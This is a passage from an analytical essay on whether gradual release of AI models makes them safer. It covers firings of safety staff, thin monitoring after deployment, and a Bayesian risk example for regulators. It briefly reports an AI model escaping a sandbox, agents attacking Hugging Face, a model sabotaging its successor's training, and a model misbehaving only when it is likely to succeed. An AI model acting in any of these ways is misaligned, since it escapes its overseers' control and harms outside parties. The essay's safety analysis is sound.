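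These reviews also depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI fired three people who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva, reports that two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed that, but one of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and frightened employees are unlikely to tell an assessor where to look.

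### The case for learning from gradual release

OpenAI's Safety Standards, as quoted by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, say that releasing models in steps lets the company learn from real use before it releases more powerful ones. Aviation provides the best argument for this. Pressure tests did not reveal the weakness in the Comet's windows, and no amount of testing would have produced the service record that now makes airliners trustworthy. If tests can never fully represent the world, somebody has to find out what happens in real use, and it is better to find out while the models are weak. Small steps also keep each model similar to the last, so experience with one is relevant to the next. A company that kept its models private for three years would eventually release something that, much like Concorde, nobody had experience with.

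The argument assumes that someone monitors AI systems once they are in use. Williams and Scurrell cite figures showing that fewer than half of organisations actively monitor the AI systems they use, and that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the American drug regulator have a plan for surveillance after release. Smooth everyday use can also make people less watchful. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) hypothesise that satisfactory experiences build trust faster than the evidence justifies, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct that trust, but they have not measured this.

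Public release also comes too late to reveal some dangers. Apollo Research points out that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, for example if the model interferes with the training of its successor.

Learning from failures works only if people survive them and can undo most of the damage. Defenders of gradual release can reply that disasters usually follow smaller warnings. Investigating near misses as seriously as accidents would make gradual release much safer. But OpenAI had such a warning when its long-running model escaped a sandbox, and other agents still attacked Hugging Face later. A model that misbehaved only when it was likely to succeed might give no warning.

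In the Bayesian example, the regulator was 90% confident that the method was valid before anything had gone wrong. The chance of a serious miss in the first year was still 9.5%, mostly because the method might have been invalid. The regulator could accept that risk and learn from the result if a serious miss means another flattering chatbot, but it should refuse to rely on the method, even before any failure, if a miss could cause thousands of deaths.
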